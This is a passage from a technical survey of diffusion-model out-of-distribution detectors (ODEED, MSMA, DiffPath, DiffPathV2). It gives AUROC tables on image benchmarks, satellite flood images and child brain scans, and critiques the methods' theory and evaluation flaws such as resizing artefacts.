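The detector reconstructs in one step but still needs many function evaluations, because it averages over so many projections. For CIFAR-10, the published algorithm projects the input 400 times, then makes 40 more projections of it and projects each of these ten times. That is 840 function evaluations for one pair of noise levels and 6,720 for all eight, not counting the LPIPS network. A smaller version with 110 evaluations per pair still reached 0.990 on SVHN and 0.761 on CIFAR-100. Replacing the consistency model in this version with a full diffusion model raised the CIFAR-100 score only to 0.763.

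### Satellite images before and after a flood

Standard benchmarks compare datasets that differ in obvious ways. In *Detecting Out-Of-Distribution Earth Observation Images with Diffusion Models*, Le Bellier and Audebert (2024) tested a more practical use of reconstruction: flagging disasters with a model of ordinary satellite images. They used SpaceNet 8, which pairs images of Germany and East Louisiana taken before and after floods, and trained a diffusion model for each region on the pre-flood images.

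Le Bellier and Audebert's detector, ODEED, follows the probability-flow ODE from the image up to an intermediate noise level t₀ without adding random noise, then follows it back down and compares the result with the input. They argue that this gives a cleaner score because the path is deterministic and a perfect model reconstructs in-distribution images exactly.

ODEED measures the error of the numerical solver. The path is reversible, so an exact solver would return every image unchanged, whatever its source and however poor the model. With the simplest solver, one step of length h moves x to y = x + h·v(x), where v is the right-hand side of the ODE, and the step back subtracts h·v(y). The remaining error is h·(v(x) − v(y)), which is large where the direction of the path changes quickly. ODEED uses a more accurate solver with 20 steps, or 5 when t₀ is small, and with enough steps the signal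 would vanish.

The experiment has three set-ups. The first treats images taken before the flood as in-distribution and all those taken after it as OOD. The second counts only images with visibly flooded roads or buildings as OOD. The third tests a geographic shift, with one region as in-distribution and the other as OOD. The table gives AUROCs for ODEED, for a single denoising pass and, in the last column, for a nearest-neighbour detector on the features of a segmentation network, which needs labelled images for training. For the geographic shift, the region named is presumably the in-distribution one.

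| Set-up | One pass, MSE | One pass, LPIPS | ODEED, MSE | ODEED, LPIPS | Segmentation features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before/after flood, Germany | 0.288 | 0.745 | 0.656 | 0.879 | 0.519 |
| Before/after flood, Louisiana | 0.422 | 0.909 | 0.690 | 0.945 | 0.764 |
| Visible flooding, Germany | 0.685 | 0.605 | 0.836 | 0.753 | 0.701 |
| Visible flooding, Louisiana | 0.734 | 0.768 | 0.869 | 0.641 | 0.543 |
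| Geographic shift, Germany | 0.863 | 0.796 | 0.412 | 0.543 | 0.936 |
| Geographic shift, Louisiana | 0.335 | 0.821 | 0.609 | 0.683 | 0.809 |

ODEED is the best of these detectors in both flood set-ups. At a threshold that accepts 95% of the images from before the flood, its LPIPS version wrongly accepts 20.5% of the later images in Germany and 24.6% in Louisiana, compared with 59.1% and 35.7% for the single pass with LPIPS.

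The German result for visible flooding seems to come from a test set with only about 15 flooded images, because nearly all the error rates in that column are multiples of one fifteenth. With so few images, an AUROC of 0.836 has a standard error of at least 0.05. The labels are also imperfect, since an image of a flooded field without roads or buildings counts as not flooded.

ODEED does poorly on geographic shift, and with MSE it falls below chance on German images. Le Bellier and Audebert suspect that the model generalises well enough to reconstruct the other region at low noise. In support of this, the model trained on Germany separated Louisiana's images from before and after the flood as well as the model trained on Louisiana did, with an AUROC of 0.946 against 0.945. This generalisation is useful for flood monitoring in a new region, but it also prevents the detector from detecting that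 the region is new.

They also ran a simpler test, separating cloudy from cloud-free images with a single denoising pass. Pixel error reached 0.851, while average image brightness, which needs no model, reached 0.883.

### The choice of distance function

All these detectors end by comparing two images, and the choice of comparison often matters more than the choice of reconstruction. LMD and Projection Regret were tested with different distances on the same two pairs:

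| Distance | LMD, CIFAR-100 | LMD, SVHN | Projection Regret, CIFAR-100 | Projection Regret, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 0.548 | 0.155 | – | – |
| SSIM | 0.624 | 0.329 | 0.629 | 0.328 |
| LPIPS | 0.607 | 0.992 | 0.775 | 0.993 |
| SimCLRv2 features | 0.713 | 0.970 | – | – |
| Consistency model's own features | – | – | 0.734 | 0.917 |

With SSIM, which uses no trained network, as the similarity measure, LMD and Projection Regret both score SVHN's house numbers as more in-distribution than the actual in-distribution images, and to almost the same degree. Neither LMD's masking nor Projection Regret's subtraction corrects this error.

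The Gaussian example shows why. If the model fills a hidden pixel with a random draw of variance 1, the expected squared error is 1 + v, where v is the variance of the input's values. This is 2 for in-distribution data and 1.25 for the simpler OOD data. In Projection Regret with squared error and a single noise variance of 1, the score per dimension is 0.043 · (m − 1), where m is the mean squared value of the input. The score averages zero for in-distribution data, as it should, and −0.032 for the OOD data, so the OOD data look more normal.

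LPIPS removes the inversion, as it does for DDPM-OOD, but brings in knowledge from outside the training set. That knowledge is essential, since Zhang and colleagues found that untrained networks match human judgements much less well than trained ones. Choi, Lee and colleagues also test a version without an outside network, which compares feature maps of the input and its projection inside the consistency model's own decoder. This lowers accuracy on SVHN and CIFAR-100, but gives 0.815 against ImageNet, where LPIPS gives 0.814. The LPIPS result on that pair therefore doesn't seem to depend on its network having been trained on ImageNet.

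LPIPS may also be poorly suited to near-OOD detection, such as telling a leopard from a cat, because it is tuned to low-level resemblance. Its designers collected their similarity judgements on patches of 64 × 64 pixels, partly to reduce the influence of what the picture shows. SimCLRv2 features do better than LPIPS on LMD's CIFAR-100 test.

Reconstruction adds most to pretrained features when the images look least like the photographs the feature network was trained on. On the six grey pairs in the LMD table, LMD averages 0.989 and the detector that uses pretrained features alone averages 0.806. On the six colour pairs, LMD averages 0.824 and the features-only detector averages 0.835.

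In the satellite results, no single distance is best. LPIPS works better when a flood changes the whole scene, and pixel error works better when only part of the scene is under water. For visible flooding in Louisiana, choosing LPIPS would lower ODEED's AUROC from 0.869 to 0.641. The best t₀ also depends on the task and the distance, and Le Bellier and Audebert tune it on a validation set. Someone without examples of floods would have to guess both the distance and t₀. The rotated copies that Choi, Lee and colleagues use to set their noise levels would be of little help, because a satellite image looks plausible at any rotation.

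## Score norms at many noise scales: MSMA

Pixel error is low on house numbers even when they are out of distribution, and the reconstruction detectors mostly got around this by using a distance function trained on other images. An earlier detector, multiscale score matching analysis (MSMA), doesn't need one. MSMA, introduced in *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mahmood, Oliva and Styner, 2020), measures the norm of the score at ten noise scales and learns which combinations of the ten norms are typical of the training data. Trained only on CIFAR-10, it reaches an AUROC of 0.991 at distinguishing CIFAR-10 from SVHN.

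### Ten numbers for each image

MSMA uses a noise-conditional score network (NCSN), an earlier model related to DDPM that Yang Song and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2019. Training adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each image without first scaling down its pixel values, and the network learns the score of the noisy images at each σ. Mahmood and colleagues keep the default settings, which for pixel values between 0 and 1 are ten noise scales from σ = 1 down to σ = 0.01, each about 0.6 times the one before.

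The procedure has four steps:

1. train the network on in-distribution images;
2. compute the score of every training image at each scale, multiply it by σ, and take its norm (its length as a vector), which gives ten numbers per image;
3. fit a density model to these ten-number vectors;
4. compute the same ten numbers for a new input, and flag it if the density model finds them improbable.

A density model for ten numbers is much easier to fit than one for 3,072 pixel values. The group tried a Gaussian mixture, a small normalizing flow, and a KD tree, a data structure for finding nearest neighbours quickly. With the tree, the detection score is the distance to the nearest training vectors. Scoring an image takes ten function evaluations, compared with thousands for DDPM-OOD or LMD.

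In the paper's formula the network receives the image itself, not a noisy copy. Tweedie's formula then gives the ten numbers a simple meaning. If D(x, σ) is the network's estimate of the clean image behind x,

σ · ‖s(x, σ)‖ = ‖D(x, σ) − x‖ / σ.

Each number is the distance the denoiser moves the image when set to remove noise of size σ, divided by σ. MSMA is therefore close to one-pass reconstruction with pixel error, except that it adds no noise to the image and evaluates the errors with a density model instead of a fixed rule. At σ = 1, the network is trained only on noisy images, so its output for the clean images MSMA uses is not guaranteed to be an accurate score.

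### Why one noise scale is not enough

The score norm at the smallest noise scale can miss out-of-distribution inputs, even though that scale gives the closest estimate of the clean data's score. The score is ∇p/p, so its norm should be large where the density p is low. But the gradient vanishes where the density is flat or at the top of a small bump, and an input in a low-density region can sit at such a point. Mahmood and colleagues saw something like this when they trained on FashionMNIST and looked only at the smallest scale. CIFAR-10 images had large score norms, but MNIST digits had about the same norms as clothing.

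They explain the remedy with a one-dimensional density that has its main mode at 10 and a small, distant one at 50. Adding noise blurs the density, and with enough blur the slope of the main mode reaches the distant one. To put numbers on it, suppose that both modes have a standard deviation of 2 and that the one at 50 holds 1% of the probability. The scaled score σ·|s| is then:

| Noise σ | Typical inlier (at 12) | Outlier (at 50) |
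|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 1.85 |

Only the largest scale exposes the outlier. But in the paper's own version of the example, the largest scale makes it hard to tell the inliers from outliers just outside the main mode, and smaller scales do better there. *Anomaly Detection via Gumbel Noise Score Matching* (2023) and *Localizing Anomalies via Multiscale Score Matching Analysis* (2024) both build on MSMA and keep every scale because nobody knows in advance which one will suit a given outlier.

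An experiment with networks trained on CIFAR-10 supports this. Using only the largest scale worked badly and three scales were still too few, but 10, 15 and 20 scales gave similar results. Raising the largest σ from 1 to 2 or 10 did not help.

### Why a small norm is evidence too

The argument from ∇p/p suggests flagging long scores, and for simple images this is the wrong rule. In the example with two Gaussians, of variance 1 (in-distribution) and 0.25 (OOD), noise of variance s raises the in-distribution variance to 1 + s, so the score at a point y is −y / (1 + s). For data of variance v, the expected squared score per dimension is

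(v + s) / (1 + s)².

At s = 1, the mean squared score per dimension is 0.5 for the in-distribution data and 0.3125 for the OOD data. (The denoising errors given earlier for this noise level have the same values only because s = 1.) Averaged over 3,072 dimensions, the squared score of an in-distribution input has a standard deviation of only 0.013, so the two groups are almost 15 standard deviations apart. Because the OOD inputs have shorter scores, a one-sided rule that flags long ones has an AUROC of practically zero. A two-sided rule, which flags any norm far from the usual one, has an AUROC of practically 1.

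MSMA fits a density model to the ten score norms of each training image, so it can flag norms that are too small as well as norms that are too large. It can also flag an unusual combination of norms that are each typical, which a test on a single norm cannot do. Heng and colleagues, whose detector DiffPath extends MSMA to how the score changes along a diffusion path, justify fitting a density with a theorem. It implies that the score norms of two distributions differ, but not which are larger.

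MSMA's formula adds no noise to the input. The two values at s = 1 are then 0.25 and 0.0625, and the ratio between the groups is 4 to 1 at every scale. With added noise, the ratio shrinks as the noise grows, from 1.6 to 1 at s = 1 to about 1.01 to 1 at s = 100, where the difference between the groups is smaller than the natural variation between inputs.

A density fit did not improve DDPM-OOD, probably because half of its distances are LPIPS distances. These already rank images of house numbers as unusual, so there are few inverted scores for a two-sided rule to correct.

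### Results on small images

The table gives AUROCs for the three density models. The second column is the share of SVHN images that the detector wrongly accepts at the threshold where it accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images.

| Density model | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | SVHN accepted | SVHN against CIFAR-10 | FashionMNIST against MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | 0.955 | 11.4% | 0.976 | 0.826 |
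| Normalizing flow | 0.967 | 8.6% | 0.970 | 0.821 |
| Nearest neighbours (KD tree) | 0.991 | 4.1% | 0.976 | 0.693 |

MSMA works in both directions on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which a rule that only reversed the likelihood could not do. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, Mahmood and colleagues compare it with published figures for likelihood-based methods. The likelihood ratio with a background model reached 0.930. JEM, a classifier reinterpreted as a density model, reached 0.67 with its likelihood and 0.83 with the norm of the likelihood's gradient. That gradient is a score at a single scale, so 0.83 roughly indicates how well one norm can do, although JEM is a different kind of model.

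The results on FashionMNIST against MNIST are much weaker. All three versions beat the raw likelihood of an earlier model, which scored 0.089, but the tuned likelihood ratio had a reported score of 0.994. Mahmood and colleagues could not reproduce that figure with the published code. Goodier and Campbell's comparison table lists MSMA at 0.693 on this pair, which is the nearest-neighbour result. That version was the best on CIFAR-10 against SVHN but is the worst here, where the mixture scored 0.826. Quoting one version throughout is still fair, because a user who has no OOD examples cannot choose the density model for each pair.

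Mahmood and colleagues also tested on scenes from LSUN and iSUN and on Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution set, every density model had an AUROC of at least 0.999 on each dataset. With SVHN as the in-distribution set, every AUROC was 1.000. ODIN, which uses a classifier trained with labels and tunes its settings on examples of the OOD data, had AUROCs between 0.985 and 0.992 with CIFAR-10.

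These figures probably overstate how well MSMA detects unfamiliar content. Tiny ImageNet, like CIFAR-10, consists of photographs of animals and objects, so a detector that separates the two perfectly is unlikely to be relying on what the images show. The test images were shrunk or cropped from larger photographs, which leaves traces in the fine detail, and a score at σ = 0.01 should be sensitive to those traces. Heng and colleagues later found that careless resizing alone can give their own detector near-perfect AUROCs. Projection Regret reached an AUROC of only 0.814 on ImageNet images chosen to avoid such traces.

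### Brain scans of younger children

The group mainly wanted to find atypical brain development without having to define it first. They trained MSMA on magnetic resonance images of children aged 9 to 11 and tested whether it flagged scans of younger children. For the older group, they took three horizontal slices of 90 × 110 pixels from each of 3,500 scans in a large American study of adolescents, which gave about 10,000 training and 1,000 test images. The younger children, 500 for each age, came from a study at the University of North Carolina.

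The comparison methods are a ResNet-50 classifier trained to separate the older children from one-year-olds, and f-AnoGAN, a reconstruction method popular in medical imaging. The table gives AUROCs, with the Gaussian mixture as MSMA's density model.

| Age of OOD children | MSMA | Classifier | f-AnoGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.724 |
| 2 years | 0.997 | 0.648 | 0.906 |
| 4 years | 0.961 | 0.800 | 0.879 |
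| 6 years | 0.950 | 0.815 | 0.746 |

The classifier outperforms MSMA only on the age it was trained to recognise. MSMA's accuracy falls as the children get older, which makes sense because their brains look more like those in the training set. At a threshold that accepts 95% of the older children, MSMA wrongly accepts 0.6% of the two-year-olds but 30.5% of the six-year-olds.

The older and younger children come from different studies, though, and probably from different scanners with different settings. A detector this sensitive to fine detail could be responding partly to the scanner. Scanner differences alone would not explain the steady decline with age, since all four younger groups come from the same project, but they could raise all four figures. Scans of 9- to 11-year-olds from the North Carolina scanners would have shown how large this effect was. The detector also gives one result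 for a whole image and can't point to the abnormal region, a limitation that *Localizing Anomalies via Multiscale Score Matching Analysis* later tried to address.

### Similar images have similar norms

The table gives AUROCs from Heng and colleagues, who re-implemented MSMA as a baseline with a separate model for each in-distribution set. They tested near-OOD detection with CIFAR-100, which Mahmood and colleagues had not done.

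| In-distribution | SVHN | CelebA | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.957 | 1.000 | – | 0.615 | 0.986 |
| SVHN | – | 0.995 | 0.976 | 0.980 | 0.996 |
| CelebA | 0.996 | – | 0.910 | 0.927 | 0.999 |

Eleven of the twelve pairs are at 0.91 or above, and the average is 0.945. The exception is CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, at 0.615, about as weak as LMD's 0.607.

The norm can miss differences that are present in the full score vector. In the Gaussian example, suppose the OOD data has variance 1.5 in half of the dimensions and 0.5 in the other half. The average variance is still 1, so by the formula above the expected squared score equals that of the in-distribution data at every noise scale. At s = 1, a two-sided test on the norm has an AUROC of about 0.51, although comparing the two halves of the score vector easily separates the datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100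 have similar contrast and texture, and may well differ mainly in where the score is large and which direction it points.

A later re-run gave lower results on the other pairs as well. Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026), in *Backbone-Equated Diffusion OOD via Sparse Internal Snapshots*, ran several detectors under matched conditions. They tested a version of MSMA on the same twelve pairs, but it used one pretrained diffusion model for all three in-distribution sets, refitted only the density model, and added noise to the image before computing the score. The average AUROC was 0.792 or 0.796 with models trained on CIFAR-10 and 0.881 or 0.790 with models trained on CelebA, depending on the type of diffusion model.

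The drop from 0.945 has several possible causes, since the model, the input and the noise scales all changed at once. The added noise may be one, because it narrows the gap between the groups in the Gaussian example. Rouzoumka and colleagues also had less reason to optimize their version of MSMA, because it was a rival to the detector they propose. In their tests with CIFAR-10 models, the number of scales hardly mattered. Two scales gave averages of 0.781 and 0.770, close to the results with ten.

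## One diffusion model for many datasets: DiffPath

Most of the detectors described so far need a diffusion model trained on the in-distribution data, and a new one whenever those data change. DiffPath, which Heng and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2024, uses the same pretrained network for every dataset. It runs each image through the network and reduces the outputs to one or six numbers. It uses the in-distribution data only to fit a simple density model of the values these numbers normally take. Over twelve pairs of datasets, the average AUROC is 0.931 with a network trained on celebrity faces and 0.850 with one trained on ImageNet.

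### Following an image to noise

DiffPath follows the probability-flow ODE from the image to noise. A change of variables simplifies that equation. Let x̄ = x_t / √ᾱ_t be the rescaled image and γ = √((1 − ᾱ_t) / ᾱ_t) the ratio of noise to signal. The ODE then becomes

dx̄/dγ = ε_θ(x_t, t),

so the noise prediction is the velocity of the image along its path. A sampler called DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit models) solves the equation in straight steps, moving x̄ by ε_θ times the increase in γ. DiffPath takes ten such steps towards noise, at one function evaluation each. It adds no random noise, so an image always gets the same detection score. (Rouzoumka's group, in its later re-run, starts from a noised copy instead.)

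At every step, DiffPath records the prediction ε_θ and ∂_t ε_θ, the change in ε_θ since the previous step divided by the step length. Heng and colleagues treat these as the rate of change and the curvature of the path. They describe ∂_t ε_θ as only one part of the curvature and leave the full derivative to future work. This seems to understate what DiffPath computes. The two predictions come from successive points on the path, so their difference includes the effect of the image changing, and dividing it by the step length approximates the full derivative with respect to t.

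The method has two versions:

- DiffPath-1D computes √(Σ_t ‖∂_t ε_θ‖²) and fits a kernel density estimate, which places a small bell curve on each in-distribution value and adds them up.
- DiffPath-6D adds up the first, second and third powers of the entries of ε_θ over all pixels and steps, does the same for ∂_t ε_θ, and fits a Gaussian mixture to the six sums.

As in MSMA, the fitted density flags numbers that are too small as well as too large. In the example with two Gaussians, the ODE of an exact in-distribution model leaves every image unchanged, and the noise prediction is √(1 − ᾱ_t) · x_0. The predictions for the OOD data are therefore half as long at every level.

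### What the theorem proves

Heng and colleagues motivate the method with a theorem. Let p and q be two data distributions, p_t and q_t their noised versions, and ε_p and ε_q the exact noise predictors for each. Then

KL(p‖q) = ½ ∫ β(t) / (1 − ᾱ_t) · E_{p_t} ‖ε_p(x, t) − ε_q(x, t)‖² dt + KL(p_T‖q_T), with t from 0 to T.

Noise makes the two distributions more alike, and the integral adds up how fast the divergence between them shrinks. Both end as the same Gaussian, so the last term is zero and the integral accounts for the whole divergence. (The published formula has √(1 − ᾱ_t) in the denominator, but the steps of the proof give 1 − ᾱ_t. With that correction the formula returns the 977 nats found earlier for the two Gaussians.)

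The group concludes that the further apart two distributions are, the more the norms of their scores should differ, but this doesn't follow. By the triangle inequality, the difference between two norms is never larger than the norm of the difference, so different norms imply different scores and a positive divergence. Equal norms don't imply equal scores or zero divergence, because two vectors of the same length can point in opposite directions.

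The paper's worked example has this weakness. It uses two Gaussians with the same spread and centres a and b, whose paths have speeds ‖a‖e^(−t) and ‖b‖e^(−t). The paper argues that the speeds become more useful as the centres move apart, but if b = −a, the speeds are identical however far apart the centres are.

Another gap is that the theorem compares two predictors on the same images, whereas DiffPath compares one predictor on two sets of images. To bridge this gap, Heng and colleagues ran images from CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA along the path of an ImageNet network, and all of them ended up looking roughly like Gaussian noise. When they used a network trained on SVHN, only the SVHN images did. They infer that a network trained on varied images can stand in for the exact predictor of many datasets.

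This can't be literally true, because if both datasets follow the same network's ODE, the difference inside the integral is zero everywhere. The ODE is also an invertible map, so it preserves the divergence between the two distributions, and all of that divergence remains at the end of the path. One network therefore can't turn both CIFAR-10 and SVHN into exact Gaussian noise unless the two datasets have the same distribution. In the Gaussian example, the OOD images end as noise with half the correct spread, which still looks like noise.

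A weaker version of the claim is reasonable. ImageNet contains many kinds of picture, and under faint noise the score near images of one kind depends almost entirely on that kind. A single network can therefore approximate the predictor for dogs near images of dogs and the predictor for printed signs near images of signs. Under heavy noise the kinds overlap, and the network's prediction averages over them. The theorem therefore motivates DiffPath, but the evidence for the method comes from its experiments.

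### CIFAR-10 against its own negative

Heng and colleagues tested the problem of equal norms on CIFAR-10. They scaled pixel values to between −1 and 1, flipped the sign of every value, and used the resulting negatives as the OOD set. The path of a negative should mirror the path of the original, with the same norms. DiffPath-1D had an AUROC of 0.500, and DiffPath-6D had an AUROC of 0.994.

Sums of odd powers can distinguish an image from its negative. Suppose that the noise prediction for a tiny image is (1, −2, 3). Its entries sum to 2, their squares to 14 and their cubes to 20. For the negative, the sums are −2, 14 and −20, so only the sum of squares is the same for both images.

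The six sums still contain no information about where in the image anything happens. If a pattern has equally strong positive and negative entries, its sums of odd powers are zero, so all six numbers are the same for its negative. Rearranging the entries of the predictions doesn't change the numbers either. In the earlier Gaussian example, the OOD data have variance 1.5 in half of the dimensions and 0.5 in the rest. DiffPath's six numbers are then, up to constant factors, the sums of the pixel values, their squares and their cubes, each appearing twice. The most useful of these, the sum of cubes, has an AUROC of only about 0.59 in a two-sided test, although the OOD data are easy to detect by looking at the two halves of the dimensions separately.

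### Results with different networks

The table gives AUROCs for DiffPath-6D with ten steps. The ImageNet network is a published Improved DDPM checkpoint for 64 × 64 images, and the group trained the CelebA network itself at 32 × 32. The column for uneven resizing repeats the ImageNet test with a mistake in how the images were prepared, which the next part explains.

| Pair | CelebA network | ImageNet network | ImageNet network, uneven resizing | Untrained network |
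|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.910 | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.338 |
| CIFAR-10 against CelebA | 0.897 | 0.502 | 0.999 | 0.426 |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 0.590 | 0.580 | 0.580 | 0.538 |
| CIFAR-10 against Textures | 0.923 | 0.841 | 0.999 | 0.310 |
| SVHN against CIFAR-10 | 0.939 | 0.943 | 0.943 | 0.665 |
| SVHN against CelebA | 0.979 | 0.964 | 1.000 | 0.592 |
| SVHN against CIFAR-100 | 0.953 | 0.954 | 0.954 | 0.693 |
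| SVHN against Textures | 0.981 | 0.969 | 1.000 | 0.471 |
| CelebA against CIFAR-10 | 0.998 | 0.807 | 0.998 | 0.577 |
| CelebA against SVHN | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.411 |
| CelebA against CIFAR-100 | 0.998 | 0.843 | 0.998 | 0.612 |
| CelebA against Textures | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.981 | 0.381 |
| Average | 0.931 | 0.850 | 0.942 | 0.501 |

DiffPath avoids the SVHN inversion with either network, though neither was trained on CIFAR-10 or SVHN. Its average of 0.931 is close to the 0.945 of MSMA, which uses the same ten evaluations but needs a separate network for each in-distribution dataset.

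The CelebA network's 0.931 average overstates the case for a universal network, though, because half of the pairs involve CelebA. On those six pairs, the CelebA network averages 0.979 and the ImageNet network 0.844. On the other six, the CelebA network averages 0.883 and the ImageNet network 0.857. For CIFAR-10 against CelebA and SVHN against CelebA, the CelebA network was trained on the OOD dataset, which the rules of the test forbid.

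DiffPath separated CIFAR-10's photographs of objects from CelebA's faces only when its network had been trained on faces. AUROC falls most on this pair when the network hasn't, to 0.484, 0.482 and 0.502 for networks trained on CIFAR-10, SVHN and ImageNet. Training on the in-distribution data doesn't reliably help. The network trained on the in-distribution dataset averaged 0.992 for SVHN and 0.999 for CelebA over the four OOD sets, but for CIFAR-10 it averaged 0.724, worse than the CelebA network's 0.830. Choosing the matching network each time would give an overall average of 0.905, which is lower than using the CelebA network throughout.

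Heng and colleagues interpret the average of 0.501 for an untrained network as random guessing. But the individual results range from 0.310 to 0.693, which is too wide for guessing, so the outputs of random weights do depend on the type of image. These outputs don't help on average, and training makes the six numbers useful.

The one-number version averages 0.806 with the ImageNet network and 0.822 with the CelebA network. The group generally recommends using six numbers, but one number does better on some pairs, including CIFAR-10 against SVHN with the ImageNet network (0.965 versus 0.856 with six).

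More steps don't help. With the CelebA network, the average AUROC is 0.929 with 5 steps, 0.931 with 10, 0.919 with 25 and 0.910 with 50. For SVHN against CIFAR-10, it falls from 0.955 with 5 steps to 0.853 with 50. A finer path gives a better estimate of the true derivatives, so accuracy should rise with more steps if the signal were the curvature of the exact path. The group does not explain this result. Needing few steps makes DiffPath fast, at about 2.5 seconds for 256 small images on one graphics card, although *SCOPED* (2025), which proposes a detector with fewer evaluations, still criticizes it for having to follow a whole path.

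How well a pretrained network covers images far from everyday photographs is also untested. For uses such as medical scans, Heng and colleagues suggest adding data from that domain. *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (2026) reports a comparison on scientific data, where no suitable network existed, so the experimenters trained new ones on the in-distribution data. DiffPath-6D then reached AUROCs between 0.929 and 0.993, but it no longer had the advantage of using a ready-made network.

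### Blurred images and the inflated average

The first public version of the paper, from May 2024, reported much better results for the ImageNet network. DiffPath-6D averaged 0.943 with 100 steps, ahead of every other detector in the table. The group later found that the test had made detection easy and corrected the figures in the final version.

The ImageNet network accepts only 64 × 64 images, so the 32 × 32 images in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN had to be enlarged, and the larger images in CelebA and Textures had to be shrunk. Enlarging fills in new pixels by interpolating between the old ones, which blurs the picture. An enlarged image has 12,288 values, all determined by the original 3,072. A shrunken photograph still has real detail at the scale of single pixels. When a test paired an enlarged dataset with a shrunken one, the detector could separate them by blur alone, regardless of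 what the images showed.

This affected seven of the twelve pairs. The correction shrinks the larger images to 32 × 32 and then enlarges both datasets to 64 × 64, so that both are equally blurred. It lowered the average AUROC from 0.999 to 0.844 on those seven pairs and from 0.942 to 0.850 over all twelve.

The one-number form of DiffPath dropped even more on faces, from an AUROC of 0.998 for CIFAR-10 against CelebA in the first version of the paper to 0.394, worse than chance, in the final version. The norm of the noise prediction had scored 0.638 in the first version, and the gain over it was a main argument for measuring curvature. Resizing is very probably the cause of the drop, because the figures for pairs of 32 × 32 datasets, such as 0.965 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, are the same in both versions. MSMA is listed at 0.907 in the first version, behind DiffPath, and at 0.945 in the final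 version, ahead of DiffPath with either network.

The correction removes one difference between the datasets, but others may remain. The CelebA network works at 32 × 32, so none of its test images need enlarging. CelebA and Textures images still have to be shrunk, though, while CIFAR-10 and SVHN images don't. Heng and colleagues don't test whether traces of shrinking contribute to the CelebA network's results.

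### Near-OOD detection

With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution set and CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, DiffPath-6D scored at most 0.604, which it reached with a network trained on CIFAR-10 itself. The group also used the ImageNet network to run two tests from OpenOOD, a standard benchmark. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution set and CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as the OOD sets, DiffPath-6D averaged 0.607, while four detectors built on classifiers scored between 0.783 and 0.907.

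With Tiny ImageNet as the in-distribution set and two collections of similar photographs as the OOD sets, DiffPath-6D did best, scoring 0.845 while the other methods scored 0.787 to 0.818. Its network has an advantage here that it lacks on CIFAR-10, because its training data included Tiny ImageNet's classes. Heng and colleagues suggest that classifiers are generally better at near-OOD detection because training on labels forces them to learn fine differences between classes.

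### DiffPathV2 and the meaning of zero-shot

Abdi, Valiuddin and colleagues (2025) propose a successor, DiffPathV2, in *Zero-Shot Image Anomaly Detection Using Generative Foundation Models*. "Zero-shot" here means that nobody retrains the network for a new dataset. The method still needs in-distribution images, because it fits a Gaussian mixture to their six numbers, just as DiffPath does. (Abdi has also applied the trajectory idea to medical scans in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025).)

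DiffPathV2 replaces the noise prediction with its squared error, ‖ε_θ(x_t, t) − ε‖², and computes the six numbers from that. It also weights each pixel by 1 − SSIM, where SSIM compares the input image with the sum of the noise predictions over all steps. The weights are meant to emphasise regions where the network's predictions miss the structure of the image.

The group's argument that OOD images should produce larger errors fails for a network trained on neither dataset. The mismatch term in the decomposition by Javid and colleagues is zero for in-distribution data only if the network learned those data. If CIFAR-10 is the in-distribution dataset, a network trained on CelebA has a mismatch on it too. This mismatch can be larger than the one on the OOD data, and surely is when the OOD data are faces. The Gaussian mixture can handle this because it flags both unusually large and unusually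 small errors.

It is also unclear which noise the error refers to. The text describes random noise added to the image, but the algorithm takes both the prediction and the "true" noise from DDIM inversion, which adds no random noise.

The group tested each change separately. The table gives AUROCs for the twelve pairs used by Heng and colleagues, with the averages as published.

| Signal | Network | Average | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 |
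|---|---|---|---|
| Noise prediction (DiffPath-6D) | CelebA | 0.931 | 0.590 |
| Noise prediction, SSIM weights | CelebA | 0.800 | 0.589 |
| Prediction error | CelebA | 0.930 | 0.527 |
| Prediction error, SSIM weights (DiffPathV2) | CelebA | 0.949 | 0.994 |
| Prediction error, SSIM weights (DiffPathV2) | ImageNet | 0.760 | 0.001 |

Neither change improves the average by itself. With both changes, the twelve individual figures average 0.946, not 0.949. The gain over DiffPath comes entirely from CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, since DiffPathV2 averages 0.942 on the other eleven pairs and DiffPath averages 0.962.

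The 0.994 is far above the 0.6 or so that most of the unsupervised diffusion detectors covered so far score on this pair, but the same method scores 0.001 with an ImageNet network. With that network, it ranks nearly every CIFAR-100 image as more normal than nearly every CIFAR-10 image. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, it scores 0.949 with one network and 0.086 with the other. A user who has only CIFAR-10 images can't tell which network to use.

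The paper's likelihood baseline gives another reason for doubt. Abdi and colleagues re-implemented Information-Theoretic Diffusion, which computes an NLL from denoising errors. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, it scored 1.000 with the ImageNet network and 0.000 with the CelebA network. Other groups' diffusion likelihoods are at chance on this pair, at about 0.52, though their networks were trained on CIFAR-10. An NLL shouldn't perfectly separate two datasets of small photographs in the same format, let alone in opposite directions depending on the network. A difference in how the two datasets were processed could produce such scores, as blur did for DiffPath, but the paper offers no evidence of one, and the variants without both changes don't show the effect. Until someone reproduces the 0.994, it is weak evidence that a diffusion path can reveal what a photograph shows.

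## Denoiser sensitivity and covariance: SCOPED, EigenScore, GEPC and DUO

Unlike MSMA and DiffPath, which use the denoiser's outputs for the image itself or for points along its path to noise, four detectors from 2025 and 2026 directly test how the output changes when the input changes a little. SCOPED, EigenScore and DUO disturb the noisy image slightly and measure the response, while GEPC transforms the image and checks whether the output transforms with it. All four start from an identity that turns the denoiser's sensitivity into a measure of uncertainty.

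### The Jacobian and the posterior covariance

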